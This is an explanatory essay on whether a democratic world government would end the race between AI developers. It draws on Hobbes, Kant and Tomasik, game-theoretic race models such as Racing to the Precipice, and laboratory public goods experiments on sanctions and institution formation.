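# Would a democratic world government make AI developers cooperate?

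## The claim and the assumptions behind it

World government would place all of humanity under one political authority. Thinkers from Dante to Albert Einstein argued for it, mostly as a way to end war. More recently, some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the idea because firms and states are competing to build ever more capable AI systems. Each developer can gain on its rivals by moving faster and taking fewer precautions. Writers on the subject describe this as a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. If an accident with such a system could harm everyone, racing is a bad way to build one. Some of these writers expect that a democratic world government would end the race, because developers would have no foreign enemy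 to beat and would all be subject to the same law.

### What counts as a world government, and as cooperation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines the term as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. For the question about AI, that authority must also be able to make law and enforce it against states, firms and individuals. The entry reports a list of minimum features from Richard Falk, a theorist of international relations. He requires compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. A world government is democratic if the world's citizens, or their representatives, choose its rulers and can remove them.

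World federation is the more modest version, in which the government handles a list of global matters and the states keep everything else. The United World Federalists, who organised in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power to control armaments. Such a federation could govern frontier AI and leave schools and policing to the states. Under global governance, states and firms coordinate through rules and institutions, with no government above them. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who prefers it to a world government, describes it as collective regulation without coercion. A treaty on AI between the United States and China would be global governance.

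In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) proposed a wider term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, which include dangerous arms races. This makes part of the claim about AI true by definition for singletons, since a world order that could not stop a race would not qualify as one. It remains an open question for a world government in the ordinary sense, because many governments have supreme legal authority but fail to control what happens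 in their territory. Either kind of world order might also be able to stop a race but choose not to.

"Cooperation" can also mean several things. At the least, it means that developers keep to agreed precautions. They could also share safety information, such as a method for keeping a powerful system under control. The most demanding form is to build AI jointly. Goldstein and Salib (2025) recommend this, proposing that the United States and China together back the world's best AI laboratory. A government might achieve the first form of cooperation but not the others.

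### Hobbes's argument, and where he stopped

The reasoning behind the claim appears in *Leviathan* (1651), where Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no power above them to keep them in check would be at war, even if many of them wanted only to live quietly. When two people want something they cannot both have, and neither can be sure of the other, each has reason to strike first. Someone who cares only about safety then ends up grabbing as much power as someone who enjoys conquest. Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence (by which he meant distrust and the fear that comes with it), and glory, or concern for reputation. All three can arise in an AI race, but diffidence is the most important to the case for a common government because it can make a careful developer behave like a reckless one.

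Hobbes argues that everyone has reason to give up some freedom of action if others will do the same, but that a person who does it alone would "expose himself to prey". People cannot rely on an agreement to do it together, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy is a common power strong enough to punish whoever breaks the agreement. Once that power exists, people can safely keep their word. The claim applies this argument to AI developers, with a world government as the common power.

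Hobbes himself did not extend his argument to a world government. He compared kings to gladiators, with weapons pointed at each other and spies at work, but he thought this did far less harm than war between individuals, since each king protects the livelihoods of his own subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the first version of the argument that a world state is unnecessary, and notes that Hobbes approved of leagues between states for as long as they last. But Sætra (2022) argues in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* that a case for world government follows from Hobbes's own philosophy.

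Much of the argument depends on how badly a rivalry between states can go. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology, above all nuclear weapons, had made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. Superintelligence might do the same if it let one state disarm another before the other could hit back. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that such a strike would require a very sudden leap in military capability. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up. Hobbes's reason for leaving states without a sovereign above them would then still have some force.

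### Tomasik's essay

Brian Tomasik applied the argument to AI in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last updated 2016). He thought governments would probably end up in control of AI development, because no competent military would leave it in private hands indefinitely. Hostility between those governments would make each more inclined to use AI as a weapon, more willing to skimp on safety measures if that improved its odds of winning, and less likely to build a system that takes the interests of the other side's people into account. For the point about safety, he cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race.

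Tomasik is less sure about the effect of secrecy. Bostrom had argued that competing teams would not share what they learn about controlling AI. Tomasik adds that they would not share what they learn about making AI more capable either, so secrecy both slows the race and makes it less safe. He does not claim to know which effect is larger.

His hope for world government rests on an analogy. The United States has one government with a monopoly on military development, so its states don't need to arm against each other. Likewise, a world government with that monopoly would make arms races between countries unnecessary. He found the record of treaties discouraging. He quotes a 1986 study in which Ted Greenwood concluded that no nuclear arms agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time. He argues from history and analogy, without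 data on AI developers, and a monopoly on armies is not obviously a good model for an industry of competing firms.

### A worked example

The logic is easier to check in a small game where two developers each choose either to restrain themselves, by keeping to agreed precautions, or to race. The numbers below are payoffs, with the first developer's given first. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

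| | Second restrains | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the second developer holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Each developer gets 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, since a developer would still get 1 more by breaking it.

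Adding an authority that detects racing with probability *p* and fines the racer an amount *F* lowers the expected payoff from racing by *pF*. If the rival restrains, racing then yields 4 − *pF* and restraint yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 − *pF* and restraint yields 1. Restraint is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, once *pF* exceeds 1. An authority that catches half of all racing needs a fine above 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 10. The fine serves the purpose of Hobbes's sword, giving developers a reason to restrain themselves even if they have no goodwill toward each other.

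The example depends on the assumption that a developer would rather race alone than have everyone restrain. Suppose instead that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each developer and racing alone only 3, with the other payoffs as before. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A developer now wants to restrain if it expects its rival to, and races only if it fears the rival will race. Restraint has the higher expected payoff if the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to restrain. The developers therefore need only assurance that the other will restrain, and no government has to punish anyone for racing.

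Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from what people who want the United States to race believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. They argue that if these beliefs are true, a race invites a preventive attack by the rival, makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own system, and gives whoever controls the system so much power that liberal democracy may not survive. Informed states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, and a way to verify each other's restraint could be enough to secure it. This is a good argument against someone who holds those beliefs, but a government that thinks the dangers are small and the benefits of winning are large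 still faces a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals may also disagree about which game they are in, and then the more optimistic one determines how fast both move.

The number of players also matters. Tomasik wrote that a race between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers. A remark in the online discussion of his essay explains that the United States and China, being only two parties, can sign treaties and deal with each other repeatedly much more easily than many unregulated firms could.

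Both parts of the remark hold in the example. In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers with no authority over them can sustain restraint if they play repeatedly and each restrains itself until the other races, then races from then on. Racing first yields 4 once and 2 in every later round, while continued restraint yields 3 every round, so restraint is better if the chance of another round is above one half. The number of developers matters more in the stag hunt. If each rival will restrain itself with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a developer with one rival can be fairly confident that it will hold back, but a developer with eleven rivals has only about a 31% chance that all of them will. Repetition is the weak assumption, because there may be no next round if the first developer to build superintelligence can dominate everyone else.

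### Five conditions

The authority in the example does its job because the example grants it several things that a real government might lack.

The claim assumes that the world government has *reach*, meaning that every serious developer falls under it. Suppose one of the two developers is outside its territory and pays no fine. That developer races and gets a payoff of 4, while the one that obeys the law gets 1. The law then lets the outsider win the race, and the government may soon stop fining its own developer.

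The claim also assumes that the world government has the right *preference*, meaning that it wants developers to cooperate or show restraint. The arithmetic does not require it to set *F* above zero. Tomasik notes that governments use antitrust law to keep companies competing, since competition usually serves consumers. A world government could likewise promote competition in AI, or subsidise faster development because its voters want cures and cheap goods soon. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist in international relations theory, expected a world government to pursue its own organisational interests.

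*Detection* is the probability *p*. The example assumes that the authority never fines a restrained developer. If it does so with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, the fine has to exceed 2.5. If the authority cannot tell racers from restrained developers at all, no fine is large enough. It is harder to check whether developers share safety information than whether they keep to precautions, because an inspector would have to know what a developer has discovered but not shared.

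*Enforcement* means that developers lose more than they gain by breaking the rules. If the authority catches one racer in ten, it needs a fine of 10, which is two and a half times the most a racer can win in this game. A firm might not own that much, so the authority would have to close it down or imprison its managers. The punishment also has to come before a developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, because after that the developer will not pay.

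The last condition, *no internal rivalry*, is that the competition must not reappear between firms, agencies, regions or factions under the authority. The example assumes that the authority enforces the rules and has no stake in the result. But if a region expects jobs and tax revenue from its local developer, its politicians have a reason to weaken the inspections and reduce the fine.

A government that only partly meets these conditions might slow a race without ending it. In a stag hunt, fines may be unnecessary if each side can see that all the serious rivals are holding back, and states might be able to provide that assurance by treaty.

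A reader objected to the last condition in a comment on *Singleton*, a forum post on the risks and benefits of one world government. *Singleton* argues that a single government would make workable regulation of AI "at least conceivable". The reader replied that a larger government automatically removes only conflicts between states, and would probably turn those into conflicts between interest groups within one state. Existing states still have secessions, ethnic violence and terrorism, and still mismanage crises, so the reader asked why a state with a more diverse population would do better.

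Other readers answered that warring parties are generally less dangerous than warring countries. One compared forests, which many governments manage decently, with ocean fish, which fleets from many countries have depleted. Another objected that forests are easy to divide into plots with an owner responsible for each, while fishing needs quotas that even a single government struggles to enforce. AI seems to share features with both, since a large data centre stays in one place but code can move. The objection means we can't assume that ending rivalry between countries would end all rivalry, though it doesn't show that a world government would fail.

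### Kant's reservation

A world government that met the conditions could still not be worth having. Immanuel Kant regarded a world republic as the right ideal in theory but advised against a single world state in practice. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that the result would be a "soulless despotism" that eventually decays into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states with no state-like power over its members. Both outcomes he feared matter for AI, because a despot could put the technology to terrible use and anarchy would let the race start again.

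Scholars disagree about which kinds of world state Kant rejected. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as opposing only a world state that comes about through violence. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant saw a danger in any established world state, whatever its constitution. On this reading, an informed public that argues about politics restrains rulers. In a world state, politics would be so remote from daily life that most people would lose interest. Its rulers would also have no foreign competitor, so they would have less reason to allow the freedom that a strong economy and an informed public depend on. Fang cites research finding that political participation falls as communities grow, though nobody has been able to test this on a community of billions. If it holds at that size, a world government could keep holding elections while its aims, including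 its preference for safe AI, drift away from those of its voters.

Some of the conditions make the danger of tyranny worse. Better surveillance raises *p*, but it also helps a tyrant stay in power. *Singleton* treats a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk, comparable to the risks that a world government is supposed to remove. Bostrom argues that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to outcompete it, intervene, or take in people who flee. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* likewise counts the end of emigration among the main dangers. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, thinks the fear of tyranny is exaggerated. History is a limited guide here. The forum post's informal survey suggests that dictatorships are not very stable, but the post concedes that no past case resembles a large, recent democracy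 with no outside world.

### Whether it would work and whether it will come

The claim is only that AI developers would cooperate if a democratic world government existed. Someone could accept it and still think such a government has almost no chance of existing this century, or could agree with the theorists who consider a world state inevitable and still expect it to handle AI badly. Evidence about how well a shared government restrains rivals is relevant to whether a world government would work, while evidence about public opinion, state interests and the history of federations is mostly relevant to whether one will form.

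The two questions overlap on how a world government would come about and when. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could bring about a federation of Europe, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent in centuries. A world government that one power imposed by force would probably start with bitter factions inside it, which would make the condition of no internal rivalry harder to meet. Even an inevitable world state would not help if the AI race ended before it formed. Tomasik suggested that global unification might be the best hope, but warned against placing all hopes on it, because arms control also has to work with the nation states that exist now.

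## A mathematical model of a race to build AI

Tomasik's point about safety rests on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The report models how careful competing teams would be if each could get ahead by skimping on precautions. A developer in this model can choose any level of precaution, rather than only racing or holding back as in the prisoner's dilemma. The model also gives a probability of disaster, so it can be used to estimate how much a policy would help.

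### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

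A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The larger the maximum µ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them. When µ is 5, taking no precautions can make up for only a fifth of the range in skill. The calculations below use µ = 1 unless otherwise stated.

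The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know about each other.

### When everyone knows everyone's capability

Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D* and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than *D* below the leader's. If it goes just below *s* − *D*, it wins and gets about *s* − *D*, which is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

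*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the formula in the paper. Teams further back have even less reason to try to overtake, because they would have to close a larger gap.

A team with a lead of 0.2 would therefore choose a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, which means an 80% chance of disaster. It would choose 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and would take every precaution if enmity is 0.2 or lower.

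The overall chance of disaster is an average over all possible leads. With *n* teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, the top team's average lead over the second is 1/(*n* + 1), or one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At enmity 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the overall chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five. At enmity 0.5, the leader's safety level is twice its lead until the lead reaches 0.5, and 1 after that. The overall chance of disaster is then about 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

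### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even their own. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
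| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and according to the paper this holds generally. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether it is in a close race. If it lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival winning. But the team has a one in *n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would then be more dangerous. These effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so every team chooses that level (or 1, if the formula gives more).

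Once capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead knows it has to cut corners on safety. A leader with a wide lead can take more precautions, but only up to full safety, and narrow leads are more common than wide ones. For example, two teams with enmity 0.5 both take every precaution when neither team's capability is known. If both capabilities are known, the leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

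A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. If capability matters a lot, this isn't very dangerous, because a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, so extra teams make the race slightly safer. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the chance is 10% with two teams and 22% with five, because the race is dangerous whenever the top two are close.

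The authors defended the idea that a team wouldn't know its own capability by arguing that researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. AI firms today can study each other's released models but not those still in the laboratory, so their situation is somewhere between private and public information.

### What a common government could change

A government could reduce the number of teams by merging them. Merging five hostile teams into two lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67% when capabilities are public. The formulas don't apply to a single team, but a team with no rivals gains nothing from skimping on safety, so it takes every precaution.

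The effect of a merger depends on which teams merge. If the top two of five hostile teams combine and keep the leader's capability, the average lead over the next team rises from one sixth to one third, and the chance of disaster falls to 67%. Merging the two weakest teams has no effect unless their pooled talent brings them close to the leader, in which case the race becomes more dangerous.

A government could also try to lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Halving enmity among five teams lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%, about as much as removing three of the teams. With two teams and enmity of 0.1, the chance is about 10%.

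The remaining option is to enforce a minimum safety level. The 2013 model doesn't include one, but it is easy to add. If no team can go below a level *m*, the leader can always choose *m* + *D* and still win, because the runner-up isn't allowed to go low enough to overtake. The leader's safety level becomes the larger of *D*/*e* and *m* + *D*, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a minimum of 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 21% with two teams, and from 83% to 34% with five. At enmity 0.5, the same minimum also gives 21% and 34%, because it lets the leader choose a higher safety level than the runner-up's own restraint would.

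On these numbers, a fairly lax rule reduces the risk of disaster more than halving enmity or removing three of five teams would, and it works even between teams that strongly dislike each other. However, the calculation assumes that everyone obeys the rule and that a regulator can observe each team's safety level. That level is the probability that a new kind of system will not cause a disaster, and nobody knows how to measure it precisely.

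Political union on its own does none of these things. If two countries with one AI team each become a single country, there are still two teams with the same capabilities, and there is no minimum safety level until the new legislature passes one. Enmity falls only to the extent that it came from nationality. A team that feared foreign domination might worry less about losing, but two firms in the same city can have an enmity close to 1 if the loser goes bankrupt.

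Union could even make the race more dangerous if its main effect were to let the teams learn more about each other. In the table, the risk for two teams with enmity 0.5 rises from zero to 42% when their capabilities become public. The case for a common government must be that it would merge, reconcile or regulate the teams, and that it could do so more easily than two separate governments.

### One prize, and a disaster that is no worse than losing

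In the model, the first team to finish wins the only prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, since advanced AI might support several successful products at once. A team that can make good money without finishing first has less reason to take risks.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model by letting firms agree in advance to share extraordinary profits. If they sign before a clear leader emerges, the agreement can in theory bring full safety and leave every firm better off in expectation. Sharing narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works much like lower enmity. It is less obvious how two states could share military supremacy than how firms could share profits.

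Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than a win by a rival it hates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of experts. The harm from losing control can be many times greater than the benefit of winning safely.

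The paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, will both race if losing control of AI is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, the race is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. If human extinction is a serious possibility, many people would put the ratio far above 8.9. But governments act on their own estimates, and the paper offers only signs that concern is rising. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

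*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, everyone suffers from a disaster no matter who causes it, so the size of the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at a loss. The conclusion depends mainly on whether one state's restraint makes a disaster less likely. If the rival will take the same risk anyway, a larger disaster is no reason to wait.

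### A race that unfolds over time

In the 2013 model, capabilities are fixed and the race is over in one step. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn over time. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a chance of moving up a level each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the top level of knowledge, deployment is safe.

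As in the 2013 model, they find that more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, taking the least risky equilibrium in each case. But close races aren't always the most dangerous in their model, as they are in the 2013 one. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, while one that is behind with a decent chance of winning may gamble on a version it barely understands. If enmity is high, helping that state catch up can make the race safer, because it could then get the same performance at less risk.

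Safety research can also backfire in the model. In one example with low enmity, if deploying at full power carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy at full power throughout. Making the technology somewhat safer can therefore lead both states to deploy it. A government that paid for safety research without setting a minimum standard might do harm, at least until the research had made the technology very safe.

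Some rivals may avoid this without a government. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### When a safety rule helps

Another family of models splits the race into rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), each team decides every round whether to follow safety precautions, and faster teams take a larger share of the market during the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a game of this type, in which a team that skips precautions loses everything if a disaster strikes. Two teams that always follow precautions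 expect 59 each, while two that never do expect 68 each if there is no disaster. If only one team follows them, it expects 5.4 and its rival expects 121.6, again if there is no disaster.

We can use these numbers to see when a safety rule would be worth having. If recklessness carries less than about a 13% risk of disaster, two reckless teams do better than two careful ones, and a rule would only cost them money. The public might still want a rule, since the payoffs leave out everybody else. Between 13% and 51.5%, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but neither will be careful without a rule. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, the game is a stag hunt, so it would be enough to assure each team that the other will be careful. Above 92.1%, both teams would be careful even without a rule.

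The exact thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but the pattern suggests that a common government is most useful when the danger is moderate. In these models, the market can also enforce precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that ignores precautions may be found out in any round, and it then loses that round's income because nobody uses its products. This loss may not deter a team that expects an enormous prize at the end.

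### Restraint through the threat of a race

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make firms hold back even without a government. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, while a racing firm's capability advances at speed 1. There is no risk until a firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the lower rate β with its rival's.

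In the simplest version of the model, the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the rate of disaster is below this amount, racing is worthwhile even if both firms do it, and lasting restraint is impossible. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. When the rate of disaster is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

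In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Both firms would prefer restraint there, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. A government might only need to get them to switch to restraint, after which the threat of a renewed race would deter either from speeding up again.

The arrangement is vulnerable to secrecy, because if firms can see only what their rivals have released, one can race in private and build up a lead before the other responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, restraint survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time when the rate of disaster is 0.9, but only about 0.20 when it is 0.7. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

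This seems to contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous, but in a one-step race, a team can use what it learns only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In a longer race, it can also use the information to detect when a rival breaks an agreement. Information can help even without the threat of retaliation. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may take needless risks, and that one that learns it is far behind may drop out. I would not conclude from the 2013 model that a government should keep developers from learning about each other's progress, but publishing who is ahead could well be harmful if there is no rule or means of retaliation.

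A firm also gives up relatively little by pausing in this model because it can start again. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, stopping is permanent, and each firm has to consider that its rival might be "crazy" and never stop on its own.

### Fewer firms, or a public one

All these models assume some conflict between safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that each firm divides its budget between the two. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk, which supports the case for mergers. With enough firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

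Their model also suggests that restrictions don't always improve safety. When there are only a few firms, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limits on computing power could then increase the risk. The researchers see some promise in a public project that puts safety first, since private firms might respond by becoming more cautious. A common government could set up such a project without merging any developers, but so could national governments.

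### Bearing on the five conditions

The models support the condition of reach, but the risk depends on which team the law misses. In a race between two hostile teams with public capabilities and a legal minimum of 0.5, the chance of disaster is still 21% if the law covers only the runner-up, because the runner-up can't overtake the leader by going below the minimum. If the law covers only the leader, the runner-up overtakes whenever the lead is below 0.5, which happens three times out of four. The chance of disaster is then 62.5%, only slightly below the 67% with no law at all. A government that regulated the leading developer but missed a close competitor would mostly change who wins the race.

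The models also support enforcement, since a minimum level of safety that everyone keeps to works even at maximum enmity. They undermine the hope that union alone would prevent internal rivalry, because teams can be as numerous and as hostile under one government as under two. The 2013 model can't test whether an authority would detect violations, but the effect of delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that it would have to detect them quickly. None of the models can test what a world government would prefer, because none includes one with voters and aims of its own.

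## Laboratory experiments on enforcement and voting

Race models assume that each developer works out its best move and makes it, but real people often don't. Some give to a common project at their own expense, and some turn down a profitable deal because it seems unfair. Economists have therefore run experiments with real money to see whether punishment makes people cooperate, whether they will set up an authority over themselves, and whether a rule works better if they voted for it.

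### A round of the public goods game

Many of these experiments use the public goods game. Four players each get 20 points, worth a little money, and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, however much each put in.

Suppose Ann and Ben put in 20 points each, Carl puts in 10 and Dana keeps all 20 of hers. The pot of 50 grows to 80 and is split equally, so each player gets 20. Ann and Ben finish with 20 points, Carl with 30 and Dana with 40. If Dana had put in all her points, everyone would have received 28 from the pot, but she would have finished with 28 instead of 40. A player gets back only 0.4 of each point contributed, so someone who cares only about money contributes nothing. If everyone does this, they all finish with 20 points, although they would have had 32 if they had all contributed everything.

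This game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, who each choose how much to contribute. A contribution is like a precaution against an AI disaster, which takes one developer's time and protects everybody.

### Moving to the group with punishment

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), in the journal *Science*, had 84 participants play the public goods game for 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, every player chose to join either a community with sanctions or one without, and then played with whoever else was there. In the community with sanctions, players saw what the others had contributed and could give up one point to take three from someone or to give someone one.

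At first, 63% of players chose the community without sanctions. The community with sanctions earned less in the first round, because punishment took points from both the punisher and the punished player, and contributions were still fairly low. By the last round, 93% of players were in the community with sanctions, where they contributed 19.3 of their 20 points on average and earned 51.4 out of a possible 52. The few players in the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

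*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports an exact repeat of the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. Five of the seven met all the preregistered criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the players who chose them did not earn significantly more. The early dislike of sanctions mostly failed to replicate, and in Valencia and Zurich a clear majority chose them from the start. Contributions also varied a good deal, and players under sanctions in Valencia were still giving only 10.7 points in the last round.

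The main result therefore looks solid, but it isn't quite about government, because the players punished each other at their own expense, much as states do when they impose trade sanctions. So advocates of treaties could cite the experiment as easily as advocates of world government could.

A player who avoided the sanctions also lost any share in the pot of those who accepted them. A country that stayed out of an AI agreement would be harder to exclude from the benefits, since it would still be safer if other countries' developers were careful.

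### When some players stay out

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied this problem with 164 participants in Amsterdam. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything to a shared pot. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the organisation formed only if all of them agreed to go ahead. Its members shared a cost of 2 points. Outsiders could contribute as little as they liked and still got their share of the pot.

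With a multiplier of 1.6, the payoffs are as follows if outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.5 | – |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| None | – | 20 |

Three players earn more with an organisation than without one, even if the fourth exploits them, so they should form one if they care only about their own earnings. The fourth knows this and should therefore stay out, collecting 44 points instead of 31.5.

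Participants instead formed an organisation in 43% of rounds, and 83% of those organisations included all four players. Groups went ahead 23% of the time when only three players were willing to join, and 69% of the time when all four were willing (94% in the last five rounds). Contributions averaged 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups that had no way to form an organisation.

In a second version, each point contributed returned 0.65 to every player, so cooperation was worth more. Groups formed organisations more often, but their average contributions were only slightly higher than those of groups without the option, which already contributed a lot without an authority (14.1 against 12.4). The difference could easily be due to chance.

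Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfairness. I think the unanimity rule also contributed a lot. If three players each independently accept with a probability of 61%, all three accept only 23% of the time, so most players may have been willing to tolerate an outsider. Players also lost little by rejecting. In rounds without an organisation, they contributed an average of 4.2 points and so earned about 22.5, less than a point below what each member of a three-member organisation would have earned. And since the same four people would play together again, a rejection may have pressured the outsider to join next time.

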